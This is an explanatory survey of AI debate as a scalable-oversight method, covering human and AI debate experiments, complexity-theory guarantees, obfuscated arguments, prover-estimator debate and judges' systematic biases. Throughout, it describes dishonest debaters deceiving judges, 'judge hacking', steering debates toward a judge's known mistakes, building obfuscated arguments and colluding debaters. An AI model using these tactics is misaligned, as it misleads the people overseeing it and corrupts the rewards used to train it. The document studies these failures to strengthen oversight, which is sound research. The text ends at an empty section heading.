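# Checking the verdicts of AI debates, and whether judges can detect biased or persuasive but false debaters

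## How an AI debate works and how its verdict can be wrong

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, or one attacks the other's answer, and a judge who knows less than either decides which side is right. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea at OpenAI. It has since become a standard example of work on scalable oversight, the problem of reliably supervising a system whose output the supervisor cannot check unaided.

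In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true from false, RLHF will teach models to sound truthful, whether or not they are. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that it does what the client wanted. But if a second AI, which researchers call a critic, points to a few suspect lines, a person can decide fairly quickly whether those lines contain a flaw. Critics can also be wrong or misleading, so debate gives the other side a chance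 to reply.

### One debate from question to reward

In an experiment that Michael and colleagues ran at New York University, human debaters, most of them from the university's debate team, stood in for future AI systems. They debated questions about science fiction stories, taken from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only the short passages they quoted, which the software highlighted to show that they were genuine. A set-up in which the debaters can see material that the judge cannot is called information asymmetry.

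One of the stories, "The Cool War", is about a Russian spy named Pashkov and his American rival. The judge had to say why Pashkov sold small arms to some Cubans. Answer A was that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, and answer B was that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. The experimenters, but not the judge, knew the correct answer, called the ground truth, which was A. They assigned one answer to each debater. The judge first stated a prior belief, which is what a judge or debater believes before any arguments, and gave each answer a 50% chance of being correct.

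Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. Debater A quoted a report that two Cuban agents had been arrested and were complaining of a frame-up by "a fat little Russian". Debater B quoted Pashkov's words to the Cubans: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge moved to 70% for B and questioned both debaters. After a round of rebuttals, the judge was at 60% for A and asked A exactly how the frame-up worked. A quoted the sentence in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car, and added that B's scene came earlier in the story. B kept quoting the arms sale and never answered this point. The judge noticed, put 99% on A and ended the debate with a verdict for A, which was correct.

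Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability the judge gave to that debater's answer, so A scored log₂(0.99), or about −0.01, and B scored log₂(0.01), or about −6.6. The judge's score was based on the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A debater could therefore score well by convincing the judge of a wrong answer, which would lower the judge's own score.

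The verdict of an AI debate can be used as a reward to train the debaters. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes training in which two systems debate, a human judges, and the developer rewards the systems according to the verdict. The developer hopes the systems will learn to be honest because honesty wins debates. A wrong verdict therefore misinforms the judge and also rewards whatever argument produced it.

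To find out what the opponent contributes, experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the judge asks questions. Michael and colleagues also ran "The Cool War" this way, with a consultant who had to defend B. The judge suspected that something was missing and asked what a dishonest debater would cite in favour of A. The consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest, called it a "tough sell", and left out the planted invoice. After a long exchange, the judge voted for B, the wrong answer, at 60%. The researchers hand-picked these two transcripts, so they don't show how often debate does better, but they do show how it can help, since an opponent has a reason to bring up what the consultant omits.

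Consultancy is also close to how people ordinarily use AI, since someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultant (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026). Such a person seems poorly placed to tell true answers from false ones. In the conversations studied in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models were as persuasive when they argued for falsehoods as for truths if the person had little confidence to begin with. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth.

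### The premise that lying is harder

The original proposal rests entirely on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a debater facing a competent opponent does best by telling the truth, so training debaters to win also trains them to be honest.

The paper's example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, which puts her ahead until Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of argument down to a statement the judge can assess, rather than listing all the considerations for and against each place. If both sides have chosen their strongest replies, the outcome of that line is evidence about all the lines they did not pursue. By analogy with complexity theory,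 the paper also argues that perfect play would let a limited judge settle questions far beyond what it could answer alone. In this original version, debaters choose their own answers and may even choose the same one, so nobody has to lie. The experiments introduced assigned sides.

Whether lying really is harder is an empirical question, as Irving and colleagues said. Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so the team tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole picture. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time to a judge, an image classifier trained to recognise digits from a handful of pixels. After four or six pixels, the judge picked whichever claimed digit looked more likely. In a harder version, the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge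 guessed any wrong one.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side wins, liar not committed | Honest side wins, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The figures in the last column are stronger than they look, because for each picture the experimenters used whichever of the nine false digits worked best for the liar. The gap between the last two columns shows that much of the honest side's advantage came from making the liar commit to one false digit.

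As evidence about debate in words, though, this is an early and rather favorable case. A debater could choose a misleading pixel but could not fake one, and there was no rhetoric or reasoning for the judge to misread. The debaters were a search procedure rather than trained models, and it tried out thousands of continuations against the judge before each move. Even here, it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only pixels with ink in them, which left the honest debater no way to show the blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

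### Four ways to a wrong verdict

A verdict can be wrong because the judge could not follow the argument, because its presentation swayed the judge, because both debaters shared a mistake or a bias, or because the honest debater could not find the flaw in the other side's case. A fix for one of these problems may not help with another. For example, a more careful judge does not help when neither debater raises the decisive point. Michael and colleagues tagged the causes of wrong verdicts in human debates. Only about two dozen debates had wrong verdicts, and each could have several tags, so the percentages below are rough.

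An argument can be too hard for the judge to follow. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen, which the debaters narrow down to one inference full of unfamiliar terms. The judge might or might not be able to check that inference by logic alone. They also imagine a debate of 100 statements before a judge who can keep only three in mind at a time. Difficulty was rarely the problem in the New York debates, where Michael and colleagues tagged 4% of the failures as confusing even for an attentive judge. Inattention was much more common, with the judge missing a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of the failures. But those debates were about short stories, which are easy material, so we probably can't infer much from these rates about debates over contracts or proofs.

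A debater's presentation can sway even judges who follow the debate perfectly well. In 29% of the failures, the dishonest debater had played to a false intuition of the judge's, and in 8% the judge had fallen for rhetoric and style. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that AI judges were strongly biased towards certain positions in the transcript and towards longer arguments, so they had every debate judged twice, with the debaters' order swapped, and capped the number of words. If a judge makes a predictable mistake, known as a systematic error, a debater can learn to provoke it during training. Some researchers, including Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, use the term "judge hacking" for winning this way instead of by being right.

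Shared mistakes are harder to see because debate relies on disagreement to expose errors. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters of equal strength, so that neither could tell lies the other couldn't refute, and the easy way to get them is to use two copies of one model. But both copies have the same training, so if it left them with a false belief, neither has any reason to challenge it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also warns that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that models may argue better for some points of view than for others regardless of which are true. Bias can remain even when the verdict is correct, because debaters can choose which true claims to present and how to frame them, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. The New York experiment could hardly have detected a shared mistake, because it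 assigned one debater to defend the right answer every time.

A verdict can also be wrong because the honest debater knows the other side is wrong but cannot show where. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest side did not use important evidence from the story when it was needed. Michael and colleagues find this encouraging because more skilled debaters would miss less, although they concede that dishonest debaters would improve too. Skill may not be enough against an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can efficiently locate. Michael and colleagues did not find such arguments to be a significant problem in their own debates, where both sides could search the story for evidence.

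### Testing a method on questions that do not need it

To the judge, all four kinds of failure look the same as success, because the debate still ends with a winner and a level of confidence. That confidence is only a partial guide. When judges in the New York debates were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. Holding a second debate about the verdict has the same problem, because that debate needs a judge too. An independent check can expose a wrong verdict, because its result does not depend on the judge's reading of the debaters' arguments. Such checks include running a disputed piece of code and comparing the verdict with a known answer.

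Nearly all experiments use questions with known answers, although debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. The usual workaround is a design called sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The experimenter picks a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group then has to get expert-quality work out of the model without the experts' help. For instance, people who cannot program might supervise a model that writes code, with software engineers as the standard of comparison.

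Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed this into a research programme in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Non-experts keep working with the model until they are convinced it is doing the task properly, and only then do experts judge whether it is. The aim is a technique so dependable that non-experts would succeed at the first attempt without experts to correct them. In their own trial, they replaced the experts with an answer key, a simplification that most debate experiments share, and tested ordinary chat with an unreliable assistant instead of debate. On two sets of hard questions, people using the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

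How much a sandwiching experiment can tell us about the real problem depends on how well its stand-ins represent it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the two most common stand-ins. Hiding a story from the judge represents the gap in ability between judge and debaters, and making debaters defend the wrong answer half the time represents a model with bad aims. But hiding a text doesn't weaken the judge's reasoning, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) expects the eventual gap to extend to mathematics, logic and creativity. Experimenters can instead use a weaker AI model as the judge, but the Google DeepMind document notes the risk that it will reason too poorly to give more than a noisy signal. Carro and colleagues hid no text and had lay people judge a strong model's debates about unfamiliar science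 and technology. Their questions still had settled answers, as did those in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which tests only domains where answers can be verified. The ethicist Sandra Wachter raised this limitation in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, saying that many real questions have no clear-cut answer and call for nuance.

Answer keys also contain mistakes. In one New York debate, the question was about the specialties of the Red and Green Doctors in a story called "Rx", and the answer choices were "blood, brain" and "unknown". Their specialties in the story are medicine and surgery, and one debater quoted the line that says so. The judge, who admitted to being "deeply confused", chose "unknown" with 60% confidence, and this counted as a correct verdict in the experiment.

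## What proofs guarantee when the judge never errs, and where they stop

The theory of debate starts from an idealised judge who can do very little work but never makes a mistake. Such a judge can settle questions far too big to work through alone, because the debaters can narrow a large disagreement to something small enough to check.

### Checking one number out of 1,024

Suppose a judge has a list of 1,024 numbers and time to look at only one of them. Alice claims that they add up to 52,100. Bob has added up the whole list and correctly disagrees, since the true total is 52,000. Alice must then give a sum for each half of the list, and she gives 25,900 for the first 512 numbers and 26,200 for the last 512. The judge confirms that these add up to 52,100, so if the total is false, at least one of the two sums must be false too. Bob points to the second half. Alice then has to give sums for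 the two quarters in that half, the judge checks that they add up to 26,200, and Bob again points to a part with a false sum.

After ten halvings, the disputed part has shrunk from 1,024 numbers to one, and Alice's earlier answers commit her to saying that it is 152. The judge looks it up, finds 52, and rules for Bob. If Alice had spread her error over both halves, both sums would have been false and Bob could have picked either. If she had given the true total, she could have given true sums all the way down, and the last number would have matched the record whichever halves Bob chose.

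The judge does ten additions and one look-up instead of 1,023 additions. A list of a billion numbers would take thirty halvings. Irving and colleagues used the same procedure to count the prime numbers in a huge range. Alice states how many there are, Bob keeps choosing the half where her count is wrong until one number is left, and the judge tests whether that number is prime.

The judge never learns the total. The verdict is good evidence only because Bob could spot a false half and had a reason to point to it. If he had picked the first half by mistake, every number in it might have matched, and Alice would have won with a false total. According to the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a judge in this kind of debate has to accept claims about large computations until someone refutes them, which means assuming that at least one debater is honest.

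### What a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. They replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as n² or n³. The problems that such a program can solve by itself make up the class P. If an AI can hand the program a proposed solution to check, the program can settle the problems in NP, many of which seem much harder to solve than to check. With an opponent who can reply, the judge can go further. Alice wins a debate of two moves if she can make some statement x that the judge's program H accepts whatever reply y Bob gives:

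∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each extra move adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. The proof takes only a few lines because a textbook theorem shows that every PSPACE problem can be written in this form.

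PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Two debaters who disagree about whether the first player can force a win can play the game, and a beginner can check that the moves are legal and count the score. PSPACE also includes simulations that run for exponentially many steps. One debater, Alice, gives the final state and the state halfway through. The other, Bob, says which half contains the error, and they repeat this within that half until they disagree about a single step.

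The proofs depend on strong assumptions. They assume that the judge's program runs without error and that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, so Bob finds a winning reply whenever there is one. The right answer must also follow from a program the judge could run, which is easy to arrange for Go but much harder for a question such as whether a policy is fair. Irving and colleagues called these results "analogies only" and did not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE.

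### How much the judge has to read

A judge who needs little computation might still have to read a very long transcript, which takes a lot of human time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore count the bits of the question and debate that the judge must read. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of these bits that guarantees a correct verdict.

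Their method represents the computation as a circuit of logic gates with two inputs each, which is possible for any computation. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads which gate Bob named and the three values Alice gave for that gate and its two inputs. Naming one of s gates takes log₂ s bits, so the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits. For a circuit of about a million gates, that is 23 bits.

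The same method works on the judge. The debaters hold the kind of debate that the 2018 theorem describes. Alice then writes out every step of the judge's program, so nobody has to run it, and Bob points to a faulty step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this to prove that for essentially everything debate can settle, the judge has to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. The judge can't do much better than that. By reading k bits, a judge can reach at most 2ᵏ different places, so if the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits. Choosing what to read at random lowers this minimum by no more than three bits.

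The paper gives a figure of around 20 readings for a million-bit question, however complex the problem, but this is really the minimum. If the judge's program needs a circuit whose size is the cube of the question's length, the same construction takes about 63. That is still tiny, but it counts only reading. Alice has to write out the whole computation, and both debaters still have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems whether the savings survive when the debaters' power is limited and whether debates between real language models show similar savings.

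### An error that nobody can find

Bob can expose a false total because he can add up any part of the list. Researchers at OpenAI found that debaters often cannot check an ordinary argument in a comparable way.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team there tested debate between people in the second half of 2019. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One was whether the water level would change when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melted. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

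At first the debaters wrote freely and the judges were paid online workers, who tended to rush. The team then found better judges and let them question the debaters, but the debates were still unreliable, even when very capable judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The opponent pretended not to understand what "the density varying" meant and asked a new question instead.

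Barnes and colleagues responded with rules that resemble the halving procedure. Each debater supported a position with two to four short claims, the opponent raised objections, and the next round dealt with only one disputed objection. Whoever won the last and narrowest round won the debate. The team also let debaters cross-examine a separate copy of their opponent, to stop debaters from changing what they meant by a word.

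These rules made it harder to dodge, but dishonest debaters could still win with obfuscated arguments, a problem Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* in 2020. For example, an argument might have 100 steps that must all be true for the conclusion to follow, exactly one of which is false. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is false. If the debate has time to examine only one step, the honest debater has to guess, with a 1% chance of picking the false one. Examining 10 steps raises the chance to 10%, and reaching 90% requires examining 90 steps.

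To the judge, this looks almost the same as an honest argument in which all 100 steps are true. Suppose the judge starts out thinking the two equally likely and checks ten steps at random. If all ten are true, the probability that the argument is flawed falls only from 50% to about 47%. If the judge accepts arguments that nobody has refuted, a dishonest debater can win with an obfuscated one. Rejecting such arguments would make honest debaters lose whenever the truth takes a long argument, because a dishonest debater can also claim that a sound argument must have a mistake in it somewhere.

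These arguments are also easy to construct, and Barnes and Christiano explain how in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the liar chooses some statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first one is. Exactly one is false in either case, and finding out which means finding out whether A is true. The liar can split each assertion again in the same way with new statements. This gives four assertions, one of which is false, then eight, and after seven rounds 128.

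Their simplest illustration uses a very large product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know it has factors. The liar claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X either. One of these claims is false, but the honest debater would need to know roughly where the factors are to say which, and RSA encryption relies on such factors being hard to find. Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would fool anyone for long, since a judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than running the test. They were more worried about the physics arguments. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments about the same questions also contained dozens of claims, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the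 honest debater on a single claim.

This evidence comes from a few debaters and one kind of question, and nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. It shows that the problem arises between real people, but not how common it would be in other fields or between AI systems.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work. Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can then trust only answers in a class called MA, instead of everything in PSPACE. Roughly, MA contains answers whose complete justification is short enough for a debater to write out and for a fast checker to verify. Much of what experts know can't be written out and checked this way. A physicist with years of practice may be justifiably 90% sure of an answer because one approach to the problem feels cleaner than another, but have no step-by-step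 argument that a layperson could check.

### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to accept this limit and make debate work well within it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires that the honest debater can always win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The method is "doubly efficient" because it also limits the judge's work, especially the number of human judgments needed.

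In the basic version, Alice carries out a task and writes down every step, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. Some steps are calculations, and others depend on human judgment. The judge needs the same number of human judgments however long the task is. An obfuscated argument cannot hide a flaw, because Bob can check each written step and has enough computing power to check them all. The proof also relies on cross-examination to keep the judge's own work small.

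People's judgments often differ, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the method to allow for disagreement. In their example, a researcher asks an AI to review the studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out one study because of a methodological flaw and says that 75% of people would agree about the flaw. When Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins the point if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%.

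Random steps in a simulation create another problem, which Irving and colleagues had left open. A dishonest Alice could choose a slightly lucky outcome at every step, so that each looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. In the 2023 protocol, each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and the fractional part of the sum determines the outcome of that step. The outcome is fair as long as at least one debater picks their number uniformly at random.

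The method still needs the task to be fairly insensitive to small errors. A number K measures this sensitivity: if the probability of every human answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result shifts by at most K points. The number of human judgments grows with K². In a task with T steps, K can be as large as about T, and the savings disappear unless K is well below the square root of T. Even when K is small, the constant number of judgments can be enormous. For K = 1, the formula in the printed protocol gives millions of samples for one disputed step. The researchers also checked the theorem in the proof assistant Lean with somewhat different constants, and presumably nobody tried to make them small. The honest side is guaranteed only a 60% chance of winning, though repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can raise this as close to 100% as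 desired.

The main drawback is that Alice has to write out an argument so complete that a patient human could check all of it. For a long contract, she would have to justify every passage. A powerful AI might also reach some correct conclusions through computations that have no human-readable version of manageable length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked whether the honest debater's work could stay limited without anyone having to write out the full argument.

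### A prover and an estimator

Two years later, the same three researchers proposed one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer ask Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each of them is to be true. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
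2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, taking into account the answers to the ones before it. Random draws turn these probabilities into yes-or-no answers, which combine into an answer to the claim itself.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
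5. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly.

Alice earns a reward when she correctly predicts whether Bob's probability for a claim is too high or too low. Suppose Bob gave a claim a 30% chance of being true and Alice says this is too low. If the subclaims then turn out to support the claim, she gains 0.7 times the weight of that round, and if they turn out to count against it, she loses 0.3 times the weight. Bob's reward is the negative of hers. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first probability.

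Suppose that in the earlier argument with 100 steps, one of them false, Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being true. Alice has to choose one step and say that Bob's probability is wrong. If she says it is too low, she has a 99% chance of gaining 0.01 and a 1% chance of losing 0.99, so on average she gains nothing. The same is true if she says it is too high. Under the older rules, Bob lost if neither side could find the flaw, but here Alice gains nothing by hiding one. Bob can also be sure that the whole argument fails while finding every step plausible. If he treated the steps as independent, his numbers would imply a 37% chance that all 100 were true, but the rules let him adjust each probability based on the earlier answers.

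An honest Alice can still win, because if Bob gives false probabilities, he must eventually contradict himself or face the human judge. She might lose some rewards before that happens, so the weights on the rewards grow each round, enough for one late success to outweigh all her earlier losses.

How fast they grow depends on what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. An argument is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing the probability of every subclaim by less than ε changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ρ × ε. An argument that needs all of its 100 steps is far from stable, because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion from 100% to 37%. The same change would hardly affect a conclusion that rests on a majority of 100 independent pieces of evidence. The researchers compare this to testing a meta-analysis by leaving out one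 study at a time. With ρ at one half and ε at 0.1, each round counts 80 times as much as the one before.

Suppose Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it. If honest arguments are stable and Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in them, then at equilibrium she answers more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of questions correctly. For ε = 0.1, that bound is only 60%. Raising it to 96% requires ε = 0.01, and each round then counts 800 times as much as the one before.

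Stability matters more for usefulness than for safety. Without it, an honest Alice may fail to win with a correct but delicate argument, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every step, but a dishonest Alice still gains nothing. One way to make an argument stable is to support every point with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. But the debate can't show whether the evidence is independent. If it isn't, the majority may be wrong and so may the verdict, so with this method safety also depends on the assumption of independence.

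The theorem also does not give a practical way to build Bob. His work stays modest compared with Alice's as questions get longer, but it includes a factor of 2 to the power of 2q, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is about a million for ten subclaims and more than 10⁶⁰ for 100. The theorem uses a q that grows like (8/ε)ᶜ, where nᶜ is the length of the full argument for a question of length n. With ε = 0.1 and c = 2, q is in the thousands, and no computer could run Bob with a q that large. The proof also builds him with a procedure that requires the right answers, so it shows that such an estimator exists but not how to find one. Experiments would have to show whether training produces a good enough estimator. Even if it does, the guarantee would hold on average over many questions, not for each one.

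### Whether one lie should lose the debate

In the halving example, Alice loses as soon as the judge catches her in one false number. Irving and colleagues want this rule to hold more generally, so that a debater who refutes one of the opponent's points wins even if the opponent made several others. Without it, the debaters would have to answer everything, and the judge would have to read it all. Competitive debate between people, by contrast, penalises anyone who leaves an argument unanswered.

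The rule is clearly right when the conclusion depends on the false statement. Alice's total could be true only if both of her halves were, so one false half was enough to refute it. Most arguments aren't like this. Someone who gives five independent reasons for a correct answer may be wrong about one of them, and ruling against them would reject a true answer. But if the judge only considers which answer looks more likely at the end, debaters have less reason to expose lies and can lie more freely. It seems best to rule against a debater whose case depends on the lie, although a judge who knows less than the debaters may not be able to tell whether it does.

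For uncertain claims, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. The scoring then has to reward honest confidence. In Barnes and Christiano's example, a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whichever number turned out closer, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Their solution requires debaters who try to maximise their average score instead of their number of wins, and a scoring rule under which overconfidence gains very little when the claim is true and loses a lot when it is false.

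If only winning counts, a debater who is losing after being caught in a lie risks nothing by telling more. Irving and colleagues compare this to a Go player who is behind and starts a big, risky fight. They suggest letting the judge give any score between −1 and 1, which would make such gambles less attractive if they lowered the expected score. They also suggest treating each turn as a separate agent, so that the agent in turn seven has no reason to defend a lie from turn two. The judge would then have to assess individual statements during the debate, which may be much harder than deciding who won.

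*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a running score. A debater gains 1 point for a reply that convincingly refutes the previous statement and loses 2 points when the opponent does the same. A debater can concede without losing more points. The loss has to be larger than the gain because the debate might end before the opponent can answer. Let p be the chance that the debate ends right after a lie that the opponent could refute. If the loss were only 1 point, the lie would earn 1 − (1 − p) = p points on average, so lying would always raise the debater's expected score. With a loss of 2 points, the lie earns 2p − 1 points on average, which is negative when p is below 1/2.

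Under this scoring, one side's gain no longer equals the other's loss, so a debater who spots a lie may keep quiet for fear that the opponent will answer with a convincing falsehood. Speaking up is worthwhile only if the debater is at least twice as likely to succeed as to be refuted. The essay's author later conceded that the case for the scheme was weak. If a liar can always find another convincing reply, the judge cannot tell the honest debater from the dishonest one under any scoring rule.

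## What theory predicts when the judge errs in predictable ways

The proofs all assume that the judge correctly answers the one small question left at the end of the debate. Real judges get some of these questions wrong, and a low error rate gives little protection if a debater can choose which question the debate ends on.

### Steering towards the judge's mistakes

The earlier list of 1,024 numbers has a true total of 52,000. If the judge misreads ten of the numbers, each as 100 too high, its error rate is about 1%. If the debate ended on a number picked at random, the judge would misread it about once in a hundred debates.

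Alice, however, can choose where to put her error. She claims that the total is 52,100 and picks one of the ten numbers, a 52 that the judge reads as 152. She then gives true sums for every part of the list that does not contain it. Bob points to the half with the false sum each time until he reaches that number. The judge reads it as 152 and rules for Alice, so she wins every time even though Bob makes no mistake.

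A dishonest Bob can do the same to an honest Alice. She gives true sums throughout, but Bob keeps choosing the half that contains a number the judge misreads, and at the end the judge sees 152 where Alice said 52.

Longer arguments offer more of these openings. If the judge errs independently on 1% of basic questions, an argument that depends on ten of them has about a 10% chance of containing at least one error. With 300 questions, the chance is 95%. The error also has to favour the dishonest side, but debate is meant for questions whose full arguments are far longer than this, so a dishonest debater will often have an error to exploit.

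To exploit the judge's mistakes, the liar has to know them or stumble on them. Debaters can learn them in training, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* notes that convincing an AI judge is often easier than solving the task. If the error is systematic, the judge will give the same wrong answer on a second look. Random mistakes are much less of a problem. If the judge misread different numbers each time, Alice could not plan around the mistakes, and a second look would usually correct them.

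### Scoring a debate by its most persuasive answer

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical framework for calculating how far from the truth a debate design can lead. Both debaters know the question and the true state of the world. They choose their answers at the same time, then take turns arguing. The judge makes one check, such as looking up a fact, and assigns rewards so that one debater's gain is the other's loss. The debater with the higher reward provides the debate's result, and the distance between that answer and the truth is the debate error. A design is "ε-truth promoting" if the error never exceeds ε when both debaters play as well as possible. A design's score is therefore the accuracy of the most persuasive answer, which need not be the true one.

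To get concrete results, Kovařík and Carey study a very simple kind of debate. The world is a long list of features, and in each turn a debater reveals one of them. They leave out lies, arguing that an opponent could point one out and the judge could test and punish it. The judge reasons perfectly from correct prior beliefs but hears only N features from each side. Each debater does better the closer their answer is to the judge's final belief, compared with the opponent's answer.

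If each debater can make N points and the answer depends on N features or fewer, the truth wins, because an honest debater can reveal all of them without help. One more feature can prevent this, even if neither debater lies. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all eleven of its cables are sound, all eleven are sound, and each debater can make ten points. The judge initially thinks each cable is as likely to be sound as not. The honest debater shows the judge ten sound cables while the opponent discusses something irrelevant, and the judge ends up only 50% sure that the bridge is safe. In Kovařík and Carey's worst case, the judge begins so sceptical that the probability stays at zero until the last feature is revealed, and the error is as large as it can be.

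The dishonest debater can also waste the honest debater's turns with what Kovařík and Carey call distracting evidence. In the bridge debate, the dishonest debater might reveal that one cable came from a factory with a record of bad steel. The honest debater then has to use a turn to show that this cable passed a later test. If each misleading point takes three facts to answer, ten of them would need 30 replies, and the honest debater has only ten.

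Some questions make the judge swing back and forth. Suppose two debaters argue about whether the number of faulty rivets among 100 is odd or even. The judge thinks each rivet has a one in 1,000 chance of being faulty, but in fact they all are. At the start, the judge is about 91% sure that the number is even, because it is probably zero. When the first debater reveals a faulty rivet, the judge becomes about 91% sure that the number is odd. When the second debater reveals another, the judge switches back. The judge keeps switching after each turn and is over 90% sure every time, so the debater who speaks last wins.

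A judge with accurate prior beliefs would almost never encounter a bridge like that. But Kovařík and Carey point out that failures that are rare for an unbiased judge might become common for a biased one, because ordinary situations may keep surprising a biased judge.

One suggestion is to model a judge's bias as a wrong prior belief and work out how badly the debate then goes, which depends on the question. If the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, their weights add up on a logarithmic scale, the order of speaking makes no difference, and enough evidence can make up for a wrong prior. Suppose the evidence presented favours the truth by 20 to 1. A judge who initially gives the truth a 50% chance ends at 95%, while one who wrongly starts at 1% ends at only 17%. If the evidence were 2,000 to 1, the biased judge would also reach 95%.

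A judge who overrates particular arguments probably does worse than one with a wrong starting point, because debaters choose what to say. In the model, a debater always uses the arguments that will move the judge most. If the judge overrates 1% of arguments and a debater has 500 to choose from, about five are overrated, which is enough to fill all of the debater's turns if there are only five. More evidence would not necessarily help, since it could also give the dishonest debater more arguments to choose from.

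Kovařík and Carey also propose a warning sign that does not require knowing the right answer. If the developer reverses the order in which the debaters speak and the result changes a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. This test would catch the problem with the rivets but miss the one with the bridge, where the judge is badly wrong whichever debater speaks first.

### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

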